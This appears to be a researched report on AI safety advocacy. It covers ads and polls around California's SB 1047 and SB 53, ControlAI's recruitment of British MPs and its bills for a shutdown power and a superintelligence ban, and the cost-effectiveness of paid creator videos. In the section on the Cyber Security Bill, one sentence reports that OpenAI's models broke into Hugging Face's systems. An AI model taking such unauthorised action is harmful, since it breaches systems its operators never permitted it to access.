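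The American Edge ads ran nationally and did not name a bill. They warned that regulation would hurt small businesses and let China overtake the United States. Many asked people to write to their representatives against "anti-innovation legislation", using a template letter about federal legislation. The ads may have made some Californians warier of AI regulation in general, but it would be wrong to count them as spending against SB 1047.

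### What the state filings show

Google reported more than $10.7 million in California lobbying expenses for the third quarter of 2024, the largest quarterly total by any organisation in a decade, according to LAist's *Lobbying activity this past summer cost a record-breaking $168 million* (2024). Google opposed SB 1047, which was passed and vetoed that quarter, but most of the money went toward fighting two bills that would have made technology companies help pay for journalism. The California Taxpayers Association received $2.75 million from Google, and a technology trade group, the Computer & Communications Industry Association, received $7 million. The two associations spent $9.7 million on media consulting, including television and social media ads against the journalism bills.

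That leaves about $1 million for everything else on Google's list, which included SB 1047. The $10.7 million still shows how much a company can spend on advertising in Sacramento when it considers a bill expensive enough. Both journalism bills died that summer because Google and the state agreed to put money into local newsrooms and an AI programme. The advertising may have helped Google to get that settlement.

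Nobody has published a comparable figure for the supporters. LAist does not name FLI or any of the three sponsors in its account of the quarter's big spenders. Their own filings could not provide the figure either, because they do not split totals by bill. The supporters had to pay for at least one full-page ad, one aeroplane and their staff's time. They probably spent far less than Google did on journalism.

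### Polls for and against SB 1047

Both sides told Newsom that voters agreed with them. The supporters' polls came mainly from the AI Policy Institute, a think tank that favours regulation. In July, the AI Policy Institute's *SB 1047 Survey* (2024) found 59% of Californian voters in favour and 20% against, with 71% of Democrats and 44% of Republicans in support. The Future of Life Institute publicised the result in *Poll Shows Broad Popularity of CA SB1047 to Regulate AI* (2024). The AI Policy Institute's *Poll* put support at 65% in early August, and another of its surveys found 70% late that month.

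The California Chamber of Commerce, which opposed the bill, commissioned a poll with the opposite result. *California Statewide Survey regarding AI* (Rosenblatt, 2024) found 28% in favour and 46% against.

| Dates in 2024 | Client | Support | Oppose | What respondents read |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| May | CAIS Action Fund | 77% | not reported | Safety tests to prevent catastrophes, with no argument against |
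| July | AI Policy Institute | 59% | 20% | Arguments from both sides |
| 9–12 August | California Chamber of Commerce | 28% | 46% | A new agency, fines for small start-ups and lost jobs, with no argument in favour |
| 13–14 September | AI Policy Institute, with a critic of the bill | 62% | 25% | Arguments from both sides, in wording the critic helped to write |

The differences in wording are enough to explain most of the gap. The Chamber's respondents first read that AI could bring California $400 billion in investment and up to 11 million new jobs. The question on SB 1047 then described a new state agency that would decide how companies develop AI, and said that "small startup companies" might have to pay tens of millions of dollars in fines if they didn't obey "state bureaucrats". It ended by saying that companies might leave and take jobs with them.

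Wiener called it "the most over the top, manipulative push poll question I've ever seen". A Democratic strategist with no connection to the bill told The American Prospect that it was "really badly biased", and was surprised that only 46% opposed the bill after hearing the question. The Chamber replied that the wording came directly from the bill. It was right about the agency, because the bill still included a Frontier Model Division when the poll ran, and Wiener didn't remove it until 15 August. The line about small start-ups was misleading, because the bill would have applied only to companies that spent more than $100 million on a single model.

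The supporters' favourite figure, 77%, came from a poll with the opposite bias, in favour of the bill. The CAIS Action Fund's May poll described AI that could disrupt the financial system, shut down the power grid or help to make biological weapons, then asked whether companies should test for such dangers and add "reasonable safeguards". It included no objections, and few people will oppose reasonable safeguards against biological weapons. The sponsors were still citing the figure as support for the bill in September, although the bill's text had changed since the poll. *Help spread the word!* told creators that 80% of Americans supported the regulation. This probably refers to a national YouGov poll in which 78% supported the bill and 80% thought Newsom should sign it, after reading a similarly one-sided description.

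Daniel Colson, the AI Policy Institute's director, wrote a fairer poll question with Dean Ball, then a research fellow at George Mason University, who was sceptical of regulating AI and would later criticise FLI's superintelligence statement. AI Policy Institute's *2.5x More Voters Support SB1047 than Oppose it in Collaborative Poll* reports that 62% of 1,018 likely voters supported the bill and 25% opposed it. Before answering, respondents read that the bill would create a state board and let the attorney general sue, and that opponents feared it would harm open-source AI (models that anyone can download and change) and competition.

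This is the best evidence that Californians leaned towards the bill after hearing both sides, but their support was weaker than the 77% figure suggests. When the pollsters named politicians, newspapers and scientists on each side, only 48% agreed more with the supporters and 33% with the opponents.

The two camps also disagreed about whether voters wanted California to act. In the Chamber's poll, 51% said the federal government was the best place for AI policy, and 25% said the state. In the poll written with Ball, 47% wanted California to take the lead if Congress did not act, and 34% wanted only federal rules. A voter could hold both views, preferring a national law but accepting a state one in the meantime.

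It is doubtful that any of this influenced politicians much. The AI Policy Institute ran a poll in early August to help stop amendments that Anthropic wanted. In it, 56% of respondents favoured keeping the Frontier Model Division and 16% favoured removing it. Wiener still removed it ten days later, along with other provisions the industry disliked, because he needed votes and the governor's signature. The institute concedes in its description of its work that AI was less salient than other political issues, and a governor risks little by vetoing a popular bill if few voters will remember it.

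### Advertising around SB 53

Little paid media supporting SB 53 has come to light, and nothing comparable to the aeroplane or FLI's full-page ad, though a few small digital ads could easily have escaped notice. The known public support took ordinary forms, such as endorsements. While the bill was on Newsom's desk, Senator Scott Wiener's office collected endorsements in *Senator Wiener’s Landmark AI Bill Awaits Newsom’s Decision* and stressed that the bill would put the recommendations of the governor's own experts into law. The Economic Security Project later listed AI companies, researchers, celebrities and civil society groups among the bill's backers.

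In 2025, the advertisers were mostly opponents of the AI safety groups, and they targeted other bills. Lima-Strong (2025) reviewed Meta's ad library for *Inside the Lobbying Frenzy Over California's AI Companion Bills* and found that the American Innovators Network, a coalition led by a16z and Y Combinator, spent over $50,000 in three months on more than 90 digital ads about Californian politics. More than two dozen attacked AB 1064, a bill by Assemblymember Rebecca Bauer-Kahan to keep potentially harmful AI companions away from children. The network said in these ads that the bill would "hurt classrooms" by blocking tools that students and teachers need.

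Dozens more ads attacked another of Bauer-Kahan's AI bills, which Lima-Strong does not name. It may have been AB 1018, on automated decisions, or AB 412, on copyrighted training data, because CalMatters' *American Innovators Network (AIN)* lists the network as opposed to both. In a few ads, the network warned against AI "red tape" in general and asked legislators to stand with "Little Tech". The reporting on the ads does not name SB 53 as a target, and CalMatters' list of the network's positions does not include it, though readers could have applied the general message to that bill.

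TechNet, a trade group, spent about $10,000 on over a dozen ads against AB 1064, far less than it spent on lobbying. In state filings for the first half of 2025, TechNet and the Chamber of Progress each reported spending nearly $200,000 on lobbying, spread over many bills. The American Innovators Network reported $40,000 for the same six months, also over many bills, which is less than it spent on ads in three months.

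The industry's 90 California ads cost an average of roughly $550 each and focused on children's chatbots and a second bill by the legislator who wrote the state's main frontier AI bill. The frontier bill itself passed with little or no advertising against it.

### Why Newsom vetoed one bill and signed the other

Newsom explained his veto of SB 1047 in *Governor Newsom announces new initiatives to advance safe and responsible AI* (Office of Governor Gavin Newsom, 2024). He objected that the bill did not account for whether companies used a system in risky settings, for critical decisions or with sensitive data, and that it imposed strict standards on "even the most basic functions" of a large system. According to Fortune (2024), he wanted a future bill to focus on high-risk uses. In his veto message, quoted in the analysis for the California Legislature, he still agreed with Wiener that the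 state could not wait for a major catastrophe before acting.

Newsom's stated objection to SB 1047, that it singled out models by size, also applies to SB 53, which he signed a year later. SB 53 covers only large frontier developers, as MultiState's *California's New AI Safety Bill Rises from the Ashes of SB 1047* points out, and it has no exemption for a large model that performs basic functions. He probably treated the bills differently because of what they require of developers that meet the threshold. A governor could accept an imprecise threshold in a bill that mainly requires developers to publish a framework and report serious incidents, but object to the same threshold in one that requires audits and shutdown controls and could bar a model's release.

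SB 53's narrower text is therefore a strong explanation. Latham & Watkins' *California Assumes Role as Lead US Regulator of AI* notes that SB 1047 had larger penalties and would have required developers to prevent other people from misusing their models, while SB 53 does not make developers liable for what others do. Legislators then narrowed SB 53 further, according to an analysis for the California State Assembly. They cut the maximum penalty from $10 million to $1 million, removed contractors from the whistleblower protections and let developers withhold risk assessments of their internal models from the public. They also barred cities and counties from passing their own rules on catastrophic risk from frontier AI.

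Newsom's expert group also mattered, mostly because it led to that text. On the day of the veto, he named three academics to help lead the work: Fei-Fei Li of Stanford, Jennifer Tour Chayes of Berkeley and Mariano-Florentino Cuéllar, a former justice of the state's supreme court. Li had publicly opposed SB 1047, and her AI start-up had raised $230 million, so the group was unlikely to recommend the same bill again. Its final report emphasised transparency and reporting. MultiState suggests the report "perhaps gave the green light" to Wiener, who rewrote SB 53 to match within weeks.

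Wiener's comments also support this explanation. After the veto, he complained that he would have welcomed Newsom's criticisms during the legislative process, when the bill could still be changed. In 2025 he thanked Newsom for setting up the group and "working with us to refine the legislation". In 2024 Newsom was being asked to sign another politician's bill, but the 2025 bill also had the approval of his own experts.

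Anthropic's support explains less of why SB 53 became law and SB 1047 didn't. In August 2024, after Wiener had accepted several of its amendments, the company wrote that SB 1047's benefits "likely outweigh its costs", but added that it was not certain. Governor Newsom still vetoed the bill. In 2025 Anthropic supported SB 53 outright, which made it harder to argue that no serious developer could accept the rules. But the rules were also much easier to accept by then, so the company's support and the narrower text can't be treated as separate causes.

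Transformer's *Gavin Newsom has caved to the billionaires* blames the veto on donors and lobbyists, including Kinney and Ron Conway, an investor and large Democratic donor close to both Newsom and Pelosi. Adam Kovacevich, head of the Chamber of Progress, had predicted the veto on the simpler ground that Newsom regarded the technology industry as the "crown jewel" of California's economy. Both accounts are plausible, but there is no public record of why Newsom vetoed the bill. Both are also consistent with his signing SB 53, which left out the provisions the industry had fought hardest.

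The ads for SB 1047 are a weak explanation compared with these. The aeroplane flew eleven days after the final vote, and FLI's page sought the governor's signature, so neither can have won the bill its majorities in the Legislature. Newsom then vetoed it. Two bills are too few to rule out that the ads had some effect, but SB 53 passed apparently without any.

Supporters made a more modest claim after the veto. Wiener said the debate had forced the major labs to be specific about the protections they could offer, and had given Hollywood, women's groups and young activists a voice on AI safety. The pressure may also have made it difficult for Newsom to veto the bill without offering something in return. He offered the expert group, which led to SB 53. That pressure included large majorities in both houses and endorsements from the *Los Angeles Times* and a union with nearly two million members,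 all of which Newsom would have faced without the ads.

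## ControlAI's campaign in Britain

Since late 2024, ControlAI has tried to win over politicians in Britain one at a time, whereas the advertisers in California were trying to influence one governor. ControlAI pays for some publicity, but most of the politicians who support it signed up after direct contact with its staff.

### Three short campaigns, 2023–24

ControlAI ran three campaigns between its founding in October 2023 and the middle of 2024. The first was about the AI Safety Summit, which the British government hosted at Bletchley Park in November 2023. AI companies had begun to publish "responsible scaling" policies, in which a developer promises to test its models for dangerous abilities and add safeguards as they become more powerful. ControlAI urged governments not to endorse these policies, which let a company set its own limits and keep building more powerful systems. It failed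 to persuade them, and at the next summit, in Seoul in May 2024, the British and South Korean governments announced that 16 companies had agreed to publish similar policies.

The second campaign concerned the European Union's AI Act, and the third called for laws against deepfakes. On its deepfakes page, ControlAI warned that anyone could fake a person's likeness from one photo, or their voice from a ten-second clip, and use the result for sexual abuse or fraud. Some critics who also worry about AI found the page misleading and suspected that ControlAI mainly wanted to slow AI down. Miotti and colleagues describe the deepfakes campaign as a sincere effort on a real problem, but say they have since decided to work only on extinction risk.

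No list of the ads from these campaigns or figure for their cost has been found. Small British companies do not have to publish a profit and loss account, so ControlAI's filings might not show what it spent on advertising.

### From an ad to a signature

ControlAI's current campaign reaches the public through ads, news stories and online videos, including some videos that it pays creators to make. Links lead to a ControlAI page with the headline that top experts consider AI an extinction risk "on par with nuclear war". The page includes the 2023 CAIS statement and the names of the company heads who signed it. A "Take Action" button opens a tool that visitors can use to write to their representatives. In Britain, ControlAI suggests that visitors ask their MP for a law prohibiting the development of superintelligence.

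Supporters on the mailing list then receive further requests, and about 2% act on each one. Around 2,000 have agreed to spend five minutes a week on small tasks for the campaign.

ControlAI has not said how much it has spent on ads for this campaign. Its leaders put its current reach at about 200 million impressions, but that figure combines paid and unpaid views, so it can't be used to estimate the cost.

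Meanwhile, ControlAI's staff write to politicians they have never met and ask for a meeting. There they explain the risk of extinction from AI, often to someone who has never heard of it, and ask the politician to sign a statement. They then encourage signatories to speak publicly about the risk and to act in Parliament, for example by tabling an amendment. Miotti and colleagues compare the process to a sales funnel. Staff track a number for each step, so even a recent graduate can work on raising it.

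### What the politicians signed

In three short paragraphs, signatories recall the CAIS statement on extinction risk and say that specialised AI helps growth and public services but that superintelligent systems "would compromise national and global security". They ask the government to keep "its promise to introduce binding regulation" for the most powerful systems.

The promise comes from Labour's manifesto for the 2024 election, which Labour won. A Labour MP who signs is therefore asking the government to do what the party had already promised. ControlAI encourages voters to demand a ban from their MPs, but the text it asks MPs to sign calls only for regulation.

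ControlAI had no supporters in Parliament when it began approaching politicians in December 2024. A year later it had more than 100, according to TechRepublic's *UK Politicians Push for Tougher AI Controls* (2025), which drew on reporting by *The Guardian*. ControlAI's *2025 Impact report*, which covers the period to January 2026, gives a total of more than 110. By 5 May 2026 there were 125, with 93 at Westminster, split almost equally between the Commons and the Lords, and 32 in the devolved legislatures. The supporters include Viscount Camrose, a former minister for AI.

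At the end of July, Fortune (2026) still put the number at "more than 125". Recruitment seems to have slowed after the spring, perhaps because ControlAI had moved on to asking for action in Parliament.

### Emails and meetings

ControlAI's founder, Andrea Miotti, reported that supporters had sent over 160,000 messages to US and British lawmakers by January 2026 (Andrea, 2026). The total later passed 200,000, but most of those messages went to US lawmakers. British subscribers had sent just over 10,000 emails by May, according to lgonza, or about 5% of the total.

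lgonza estimates that those emails directly won only about 5 to 10 of the 125 signatories. That is at least 1,000 emails for each signature. Meetings were far more productive: ControlAI held more than 160, and about 48.5% of the politicians who did not already support the campaign signed after being briefed.

If all 160 meetings were with different politicians who had not yet signed, the briefings produced nearly 80 signatures. Constituents' emails account for another 5 to 10, which leaves around 40 politicians who signed in some other way. Some signed by email without a meeting, and others in person before their briefing started. Briefings therefore explain most of the result, and other direct contact with staff probably explains much of the rest.

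An ad could have led to a signature by prompting someone to write to their MP. By lgonza's estimate, ads led to at most ten signatures this way, and probably fewer, since many of the people who wrote may have found the campaign through a free video or a news story. Ads may also have helped indirectly, because an MP who has received several letters about superintelligence may be more willing to accept a meeting. ControlAI's *Superintelligent AI* partly credits constituents' messages for lawmakers' support. But most of the emails came in the second half of 2025 or later, after the briefings were well under way.

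### How ControlAI compares with other British campaigns

In May 2026, lgonza and co-authors compared ControlAI's recruitment with that of eight other British campaigns to find out whether 125 signatures in 16 months was a lot. They disclose that they belong to Torchbearer Community, a group founded by some of ControlAI's staff, and that ControlAI commented on their draft, so they are not independent judges.

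The comparison covers eight campaigns chosen to differ in method, size and cause. For each, it lists the number of endorsements, the time taken to win them, the number of staff working on Parliament and the campaign's advantages at launch. Three are hard to compare with ControlAI because they counted something else: Greenpeace counted pledges from voters, the Palestine Solidarity Campaign counted local councillors, and the development charity Results UK counted members of parliamentary groups.

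The table shows ControlAI and the other five. The last column divides endorsements by years and by the authors' estimates of parliamentary staff.

| Campaign and launch year | Aim | Endorsements | Period | Parliamentary staff | Endorsements per staff member per year |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| ControlAI (2024) | Binding rules for the most powerful AI | 125 | 16 months | about 3 | about 31 |
| People's Pledge (2011) | A referendum on EU membership | 87 | 12 months | 3–5 | 17–29 |
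| Zero Hour (2020) | A climate and nature bill | 246 | 5.5 years | 1–2 | 22–45 |
| The Big Ask (2005) | A binding climate law | 412 | 3.5 years | 10–20 | 6–12 |
| Net Zero Scrutiny Group (2022) | Opposition to net zero policies | about 50 | 3 years | 0.5–2, informal | 8–33 |
| Conservative Environment Network (2010) | Conservative support for the environment | over 130 at its peak | 15 years | 3–5 | 2–3 |

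The authors conclude that ControlAI was among the fastest and most efficient of these campaigns. It won about 94 endorsements a year, and they consider only the People's Pledge and the Big Ask comparably fast. They add that ControlAI started without insider founders, political contacts, celebrity supporters, existing public concern or an established organisation, while every other campaign had at least one.

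ControlAI's speed in winning supporters looks less unusual when only MPs are counted. It had won about 46 MPs by May 2026, or roughly 35 a year. Zero Hour won 192 in five and a half years, which is also about 35 a year, and the People's Pledge won 87 in one year. ControlAI's lead over Zero Hour in efficiency is also uncertain, because it disappears if Zero Hour had one person working on Parliament instead of two. New campaigns tend to look better on this measure because the most sympathetic politicians usually sign first.

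The governing party had already promised binding regulation, which was another advantage for ControlAI that the paper does not count. But ControlAI's cause was new to most politicians. The paper identifies only one sitting legislator anywhere, the US congressman Ted Lieu, who had signed a statement on extinction risk from AI before the campaign began. Reaching 125 politicians from that start with about three parliamentary staff is impressive, even if it was not exceptionally fast.

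The comparison measures recruitment, and the paper acknowledges that signatures are not the same as influence on policy. The comparison also can't show how many signatories would have come to similar views without a briefing, given the amount of news coverage of AI. The paper points out that the campaigns that brought about major change also built public support, which is an argument for advertising. Friends of the Earth's Big Ask, which led to the Climate Change Act 2008, had a coalition of more than 100 organisations and about 200,000 people writing to their MPs, compared with 10,000 emails in ControlAI's campaign.

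### What followed in Parliament

The House of Lords held two debates in January 2026, one on extinction risk and one on a possible moratorium on superintelligence. In the 29 January debate, transcribed in Parallel Parliament's *Superintelligent AI* (2026), one peer said they were "no Luddite" and urged the government to seek an international agreement. Such debates pressure ministers to respond publicly but do not change the law.

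On 18 March, the Labour MP Alex Sobel, one of ControlAI's supporters, proposed an amendment to the government's Cyber Security and Resilience Bill. ControlAI helped draft it, and 11 MPs from Labour, the Conservatives and Plaid Cymru co-sponsored it. The amendment, NC12, would have let a minister order the shutdown of data centres or AI systems in an emergency that threatened critical infrastructure, national security or many lives. The minister would also have had to report on the causes of such emergencies, including the development of superintelligence.

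UK Parliament's *"Last-resort" powers in respect of data centres and AI models* showed no decision on NC12 by 3 June, and there is no known vote on it. The bill later passed the Commons, after MPs had voted down several other changes. One of these, a register of states that threaten British cyber security, lost by 258 votes to 151, according to Valerie Vaz MP's *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems) Bill*.

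Peers revived the idea of an emergency shutdown power in September, when they called for an AI "kill switch" (Kelly, 2026, *An AI kill switch 'only solves half the problem' with national security*). The government rejected it within days, arguing that blocking a dangerous model in Britain would do little if people could still use or build it elsewhere (Slashdot, 2026, *UK Government Rejects 'Kill Switch' Idea For Dangerous AI*). This is a fair objection to a national power to contain superintelligence, but it is weaker against NC12's other purpose, since a minister might still need to shut down a British data centre that was causing harm in Britain.

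The government then tabled its own amendment on 19 October to help it understand how AI security incidents happen and prevent more of them, according to Telecompaper's *UK govt moves to enhance protections against AI cyber threats*. Smith (2026) argues in *Britain is quietly seeking powers over foreign AI firms* that the amendment would give ministers very broad discretion to inspect AI companies anywhere in the world. MPs were still voting on changes from the Lords on 24 November, according to Ayes and Noes' *Cyber Security and Resilience (Network and Information Systems)* (2026).

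ControlAI's supporters had raised the subject in the same bill seven months earlier, so they may have influenced the government's amendment. But OpenAI's models had broken into Hugging Face's systems in the meantime, which gave ministers a reason to act even without lobbying.

On 8 September, Sobel also introduced a bill to ban the development, deployment and operation of superintelligence. ControlAI had drafted it, according to Pinsent Masons' *Lawmakers seek ban on ‘superintelligent’ AI*. Three days later, more than 70 MPs and peers asked the prime minister, Andy Burnham, to support the bill and to pursue an international agreement during Britain's presidency of the G20 in 2027. Stan (2026) reported in *70 UK lawmakers want a superintelligence ban, No 10 says no* that they included 15 former ministers and a former head of the civil service.

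The government said the bill was not the right approach. The Commons scheduled the bill's second reading, the first debate on its principles, for Friday 13 November. Bills from backbenchers rarely become law, and one without government support has very little chance.

The first debate in the Commons chamber on regulating advanced AI was scheduled for 19 November. Ben Lake, a Plaid Cymru MP who had signed ControlAI's statement, was to open it by calling for binding rules and limits on "runaway machine intelligence", according to Davies (2026) in *Ben Lake to lead first Commons debate on regulating advanced AI*.

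### Does signing cost an MP anything?

Sceptics of the campaign argue that these signatures show little commitment, because a backbencher can sign a general statement after one meeting and never mention the subject again. In February 2026, 33 MPs signed an early day motion, a device MPs use to record an opinion, calling for restrictions on AI chatbots. About 35 MPs had signed ControlAI's statement at the time. On this view, the statement may mostly show that a few dozen MPs are uneasy about AI and willing to say so.

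ControlAI's leaders reply that policy experts had warned them politicians would not discuss extinction at all. lgonza considers the request demanding because signatories publicly support regulation on a technical and somewhat controversial subject. ControlAI also treats the signature as a first step, and counts how often the politicians it has briefed go on to speak or write about extinction risk or preventing superintelligence. One signatory argued for binding rules in LabourList's *AI superintelligence regulation is what we owe voters of this generation* (2025) and proposed the government's AI Security Institute as the regulator.

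By spring 2026 ControlAI had counted 21 such public declarations in Britain. Even if each came from a different signatory, about five in six signatories had not yet done more than sign, so the sceptics were right about most of them.

The September letter is better evidence of commitment, because signatories from the governing party asked for a ban that their prime minister opposed, and those from the opposition asked for one that few of their leaders had endorsed. More than 70 people at Westminster signed it, compared with 93 who had signed the milder statement by May. The two lists may not fully overlap, and the summer's AI incidents may have persuaded some people to sign the letter. Still, support did not collapse when ControlAI asked for more. A few MPs, especially Sobel, have also spent their own parliamentary time on the issue, which suggests the commitment is real.

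### The $50 million proposal

ControlAI now wants to repeat its British campaign on a much larger scale. Miotti and colleagues estimate that it needs about $50 million a year to have a real chance of securing an international ban on superintelligence, though they say the figure could be anywhere from $30 million to $80 million. ControlAI does not have that money, and Miotti and colleagues are asking large donors for it.

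Besides the $16 million for advertising space, or 32% of the total, the plan includes:

- about 18 people to brief members of the US Congress and six to approach state legislators;
- more than three times the present effort in Britain, with more attention to ministers and legislation;
- teams as large as the current British one in every other G7 country and at the EU's institutions;
- about six people to run and test the ads.

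The budget would give the United States 60% of the ad spending. It includes no figure for Britain, and uses three unnamed G7 countries as an example of where the rest might go. The ads are expected to get about 2 billion impressions in the US. If the $16 million is the worldwide total, the American share is $9.6 million. At the cited average YouTube price of about $9 per thousand impressions, that would buy only about 1.1 billion, so reaching 2 billion would require cheaper ads or a lot of unpaid sharing.

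ControlAI hopes to increase its supporters from 180,000 to 2 million within a year. If 2% still responded to each appeal, one email could produce 40,000 messages to lawmakers. People recruited through mass advertising may well be less committed than the first supporters. ControlAI allows for some decline in the response rate, but not a tenfold one.

Miotti and colleagues put the chance of an international ban at about 10% with $50 million a year, and about 30% with $500 million. They say these figures come mostly from "gut feeling". In a discussion titled *$50 million a year for a 10% chance to ban ASI*, one reader asked why the higher figure was 30% rather than 3% or 0.3%. Another replied that people in that community often use such numbers simply to state how confident they are.

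The estimate comes with a list of six hurdles. For example, ControlAI would have to keep a good internal culture while growing very fast, and superintelligence would have to become one of the ten most prominent issues in the US and two or three other major countries. The last hurdle is a ban that the US and China both join, or a coalition strong enough to deter those who stay out. If the hurdles were independent, each would need about a 68% chance of success to give a 10% chance of clearing all six. That looks optimistic for the last one, although clearing the earlier hurdles would make it easier.

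ControlAI's results in Britain support the plan to hire more people to brief politicians much more strongly than they support the plan to buy ads. The argument for the ads is that briefings alone won't be enough, because a ban would be costly and governments will accept the cost only under pressure from many parts of society. Britain's government has so far refused to back a ban despite the briefings, which fits that argument, but ControlAI has not yet shown that advertising can create the pressure.

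## Paying online creators to explain AI risk

ControlAI has drawn far more views through other creators' YouTube channels than through its own. The videos on its own channel in 2025 and early 2026 together drew just over 8,000 views, according to The Philadelphia Inquirer's *Inside a growing movement warning AI could turn on humanity*. One video that it paid another channel to collaborate on drew 1.6 million views, and an episode it sponsored of the science channel SciShow drew 1.8 million.

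Companies routinely pay creators. A tracking service counted 65,759 sponsored YouTube videos in the first half of 2025, 54% more than a year earlier, according to Axios' *YouTube sponsorships surge 54% as brands bet on creators* (2025). AI safety groups were late to adopt the practice because their donors had spent the previous decade trying to win over elite institutions.

### Sponsorships, grants and a fellowship

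The money takes four main forms. A sponsored segment is an ad that a creator reads during a video on another subject. A commissioned video is one that the sponsor pays for in full and may help write. A grant supports a creator's work for months, and a paid fellowship covers living costs for a fixed period and provides training.

ControlAI's best-documented deal was a video it commissioned from Rational Animations, an animation channel, about AI progressing from chatbots to systems beyond human control. According to *RA x ControlAI video*, one of the channel's writers wrote the script with Andrea Miotti, ControlAI's founder, and ControlAI commented on successive drafts. The film ends by asking viewers to support ControlAI. It had 1.4 million views by September 2025, so it may be the collaboration that later reached 1.6 million.

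Viewers found two mistakes that the channel and its sponsor had missed. The narrator said the founders of every top AI company had warned of extinction, but nobody could point to such a warning from the founder of DeepSeek. The film also cited a theorem about what neural networks can represent as evidence that large models will match humans at any intellectual task, but the theorem doesn't address how well networks learn. The channel accepted both corrections, but the script's main author disputed the second.

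The amounts ControlAI paid for these videos are not public. Drew Spartz, who runs the AI safety channel Species, estimates that sponsors pay $30,000 to $70,000 for a long video that gets a million views. At that rate, the SciShow episode would have cost between $54,000 and $126,000, though sponsors normally agree on a price before anyone knows how many people will watch, so they risk getting fewer views than expected. An earlier SciShow episode made with FLI had about 195,000 views at one count, roughly a ninth as many as ControlAI's.

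FLI has mostly used grants. It started its Digital Media Accelerator in 2025 and had funded 30 projects by April 2026, The Philadelphia Inquirer reports. The application form lists a planned budget of $100,000 a month. A full year at that rate would cost $1.2 million, or $40,000 for each of the 30 projects, but FLI has not published what it paid.

The Future of Life Institute's *Digital Media Accelerator* page invites proposals for explainer series, podcasts, newsletters and daily AI news on TikTok. FLI prefers creators who already have a following and will cover the subject repeatedly. In September 2026 it gave priority to three topics: the industry's race to replace people, harmful incidents, and loss of control over advanced AI. The creators write their own material, but FLI strongly influences their choice of topics.

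The Frame Fellowship, founded by Akshyae Singh and Austin Chen, trains creators in San Francisco. Chen also works on Manifund, a site where donors fund projects. The call for applicants, *The Frame Fellowship*, offered flights, housing, meals, a stipend and production help. During the eight-week fellowship, 60% of each fellow's content had to be about AI's impact on society, which could include videos about jobs as well as catastrophe. The Center for Humane Technology's *CHT's Emerging Voices in AI and Society Fellowship* has stricter output requirements. Fellows must produce a major piece of work and at least one op-ed, and the program pays $30,000 in stages.

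Frame's first 11 fellows, chosen from more than 150 applicants, made over 260 pieces of content between January and March 2026. Singh (2026), in *The Quest To Find The Next Big Communicators In AI Safety*, estimates that these got more than 7 million views, or about 27,000 per piece. He was recruiting staff and seeking donations in the same post, so he had reason to present the results well. He also reports that 60% of the fellows later received funding or contracts from FLI, ControlAI and other groups. FLI gave one fellow enough to make videos full-time for a year. A second group of 14 started that autumn, according to *Meet the Fellows*.

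Donors have been less keen to divide money among many small creators. In late 2025, Singh's *The first AI Safety Creator Affiliate Program* sought $55,000 to work with more than 100 creators who each had between 10,000 and 100,000 followers. Six days before the deadline, Singh had raised nothing.

### What a dollar buys

Abramovitch and Chen (2025), in *Early work on "GiveWell for AI Safety"*, tried to compare AI safety channels by cost, much as the charity evaluator GiveWell compares health programmes. Marcus Abramovitch, who helps to distribute Manifund's money, did most of the analysis. He measured each channel in quality-adjusted viewer-minutes:

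Quality-adjusted viewer-minutes = views × video length × share watched × audience quality × fidelity × alignment of message

He then divided the total by the channel's cost.

Abramovitch wrote a program to collect views and video lengths from YouTube. After talking to creators, he assumed that viewers watch 33% of a video on average, but used a creator's own data when he could get it. He counted equipment, editing and the market value of the creator's time as costs, even if nobody had paid for that time, and subtracted ad and sponsor income from the total.

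The last three terms are his own judgements:

- Audience quality is 1 for a person picked at random from the world's population, and higher for people with more money, talent or influence. Most values should fall between 1 and 10.
- Fidelity measures how well a video gets an important message across, compared with the average video by Robert Miles, who has explained AI safety on YouTube for about ten years. If Abramovitch would trade two minutes of a video for one minute of Miles, its fidelity is 0.5.
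- Alignment runs from 1, for exactly the message the funder wants, to −1 for its opposite.

For Miles, Abramovitch estimated 31.6 million viewer-minutes and a cost of $1 million, based on ten years at $100,000 a year. He assigned weights of 12 for audience quality and 1 each for fidelity and alignment. Multiplying 31.6 million by 12 and dividing by $1 million gives 379 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. Without the audience weight, the result is 32.

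Miles then supplied better data from YouTube's records, which showed 46.4 million minutes on his channel. He estimated another 97.3 million for his appearances on Computerphile, a computing channel he doesn't run. He also said he had received only about $300,000 in funding. The table shows his row recalculated with each change.

| Inputs for Robert Miles | Viewer-minutes | Cost | Minutes per dollar | Quality-adjusted minutes per dollar |
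|---|---|---|---|---|
| Abramovitch's estimate | 31.6 million | $1 million | 32 | 379 |
| Miles's data for his own channel | 46.4 million | $1 million | 46 | 557 |
| Computerphile added | 143.7 million | $1 million | 144 | 1,724 |
| Computerphile added, grants as the only cost | 143.7 million | $300,000 | 479 | 5,747 |

Chen defended the $1 million as a rough allowance for the income Miles gave up. The last two rows leave out what Computerphile spent on its videos, so 557 is probably the fairest figure. But the measure can vary fifteenfold for one well-known creator, so it can't be used to rank channels with similar scores.

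In the original ranking, Species and the podcast Cognitive Revolution ranked highest, helped by their income from ads and sponsors. Well-produced videos of 5 to 30 minutes also did well, while most long podcasts and short clips did poorly. Rational Animations came eighth despite having the most views, because it had spent $4.4 million, more than all the other channels combined. The interview show Doom Debates was third from last.

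Abramovitch concluded that good channels deliver roughly 150 to 300 quality-adjusted minutes per dollar. He estimated that paying YouTube to promote an existing video would buy about 8 minutes per dollar, and that a Super Bowl ad would buy about the same, or 24 after adjusting for its American audience. This comparison overstates the channels' advantage because the figure for YouTube promotion isn't adjusted for quality. On Abramovitch's original numbers, Miles delivers 47 times as many minutes per dollar as YouTube promotion with the quality weights, but only 4 times as many without them.

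### Objections to counting minutes

One reader compared measuring viewer-minutes to counting the bed nets a charity hands out instead of the malaria cases it prevents. People can watch a video to the end without changing their minds.

In *Rethinking The Impact Of AI Safety Videos* (2025), Michaël Trazzi, a film-maker whose own channels had ranked badly, proposed counting the actions viewers take. He pointed to a video by the small channel Siliconversations about ControlAI's tool for emailing politicians. The video led to more than 2,000 emails from at most 80,000 views, or at least one for every 40 views. The Rational Animations film had about 18 times as many views but led to far fewer emails, according to people Trazzi spoke to at the channel and at ControlAI. He thought Siliconversations did better because its whole video was about sending the email.

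Emails are an imperfect measure too. ControlAI needed at least 1,000 emails for each British politician it won over, and Trazzi concedes that a video may start a career change that takes years. He reports in *SB 1047 Documentary* that his own film on the bill had only 20,000 views and 2,500 hours of viewing. But a policy course at Berkeley now requires it, an effect that neither minutes watched nor emails sent would measure.

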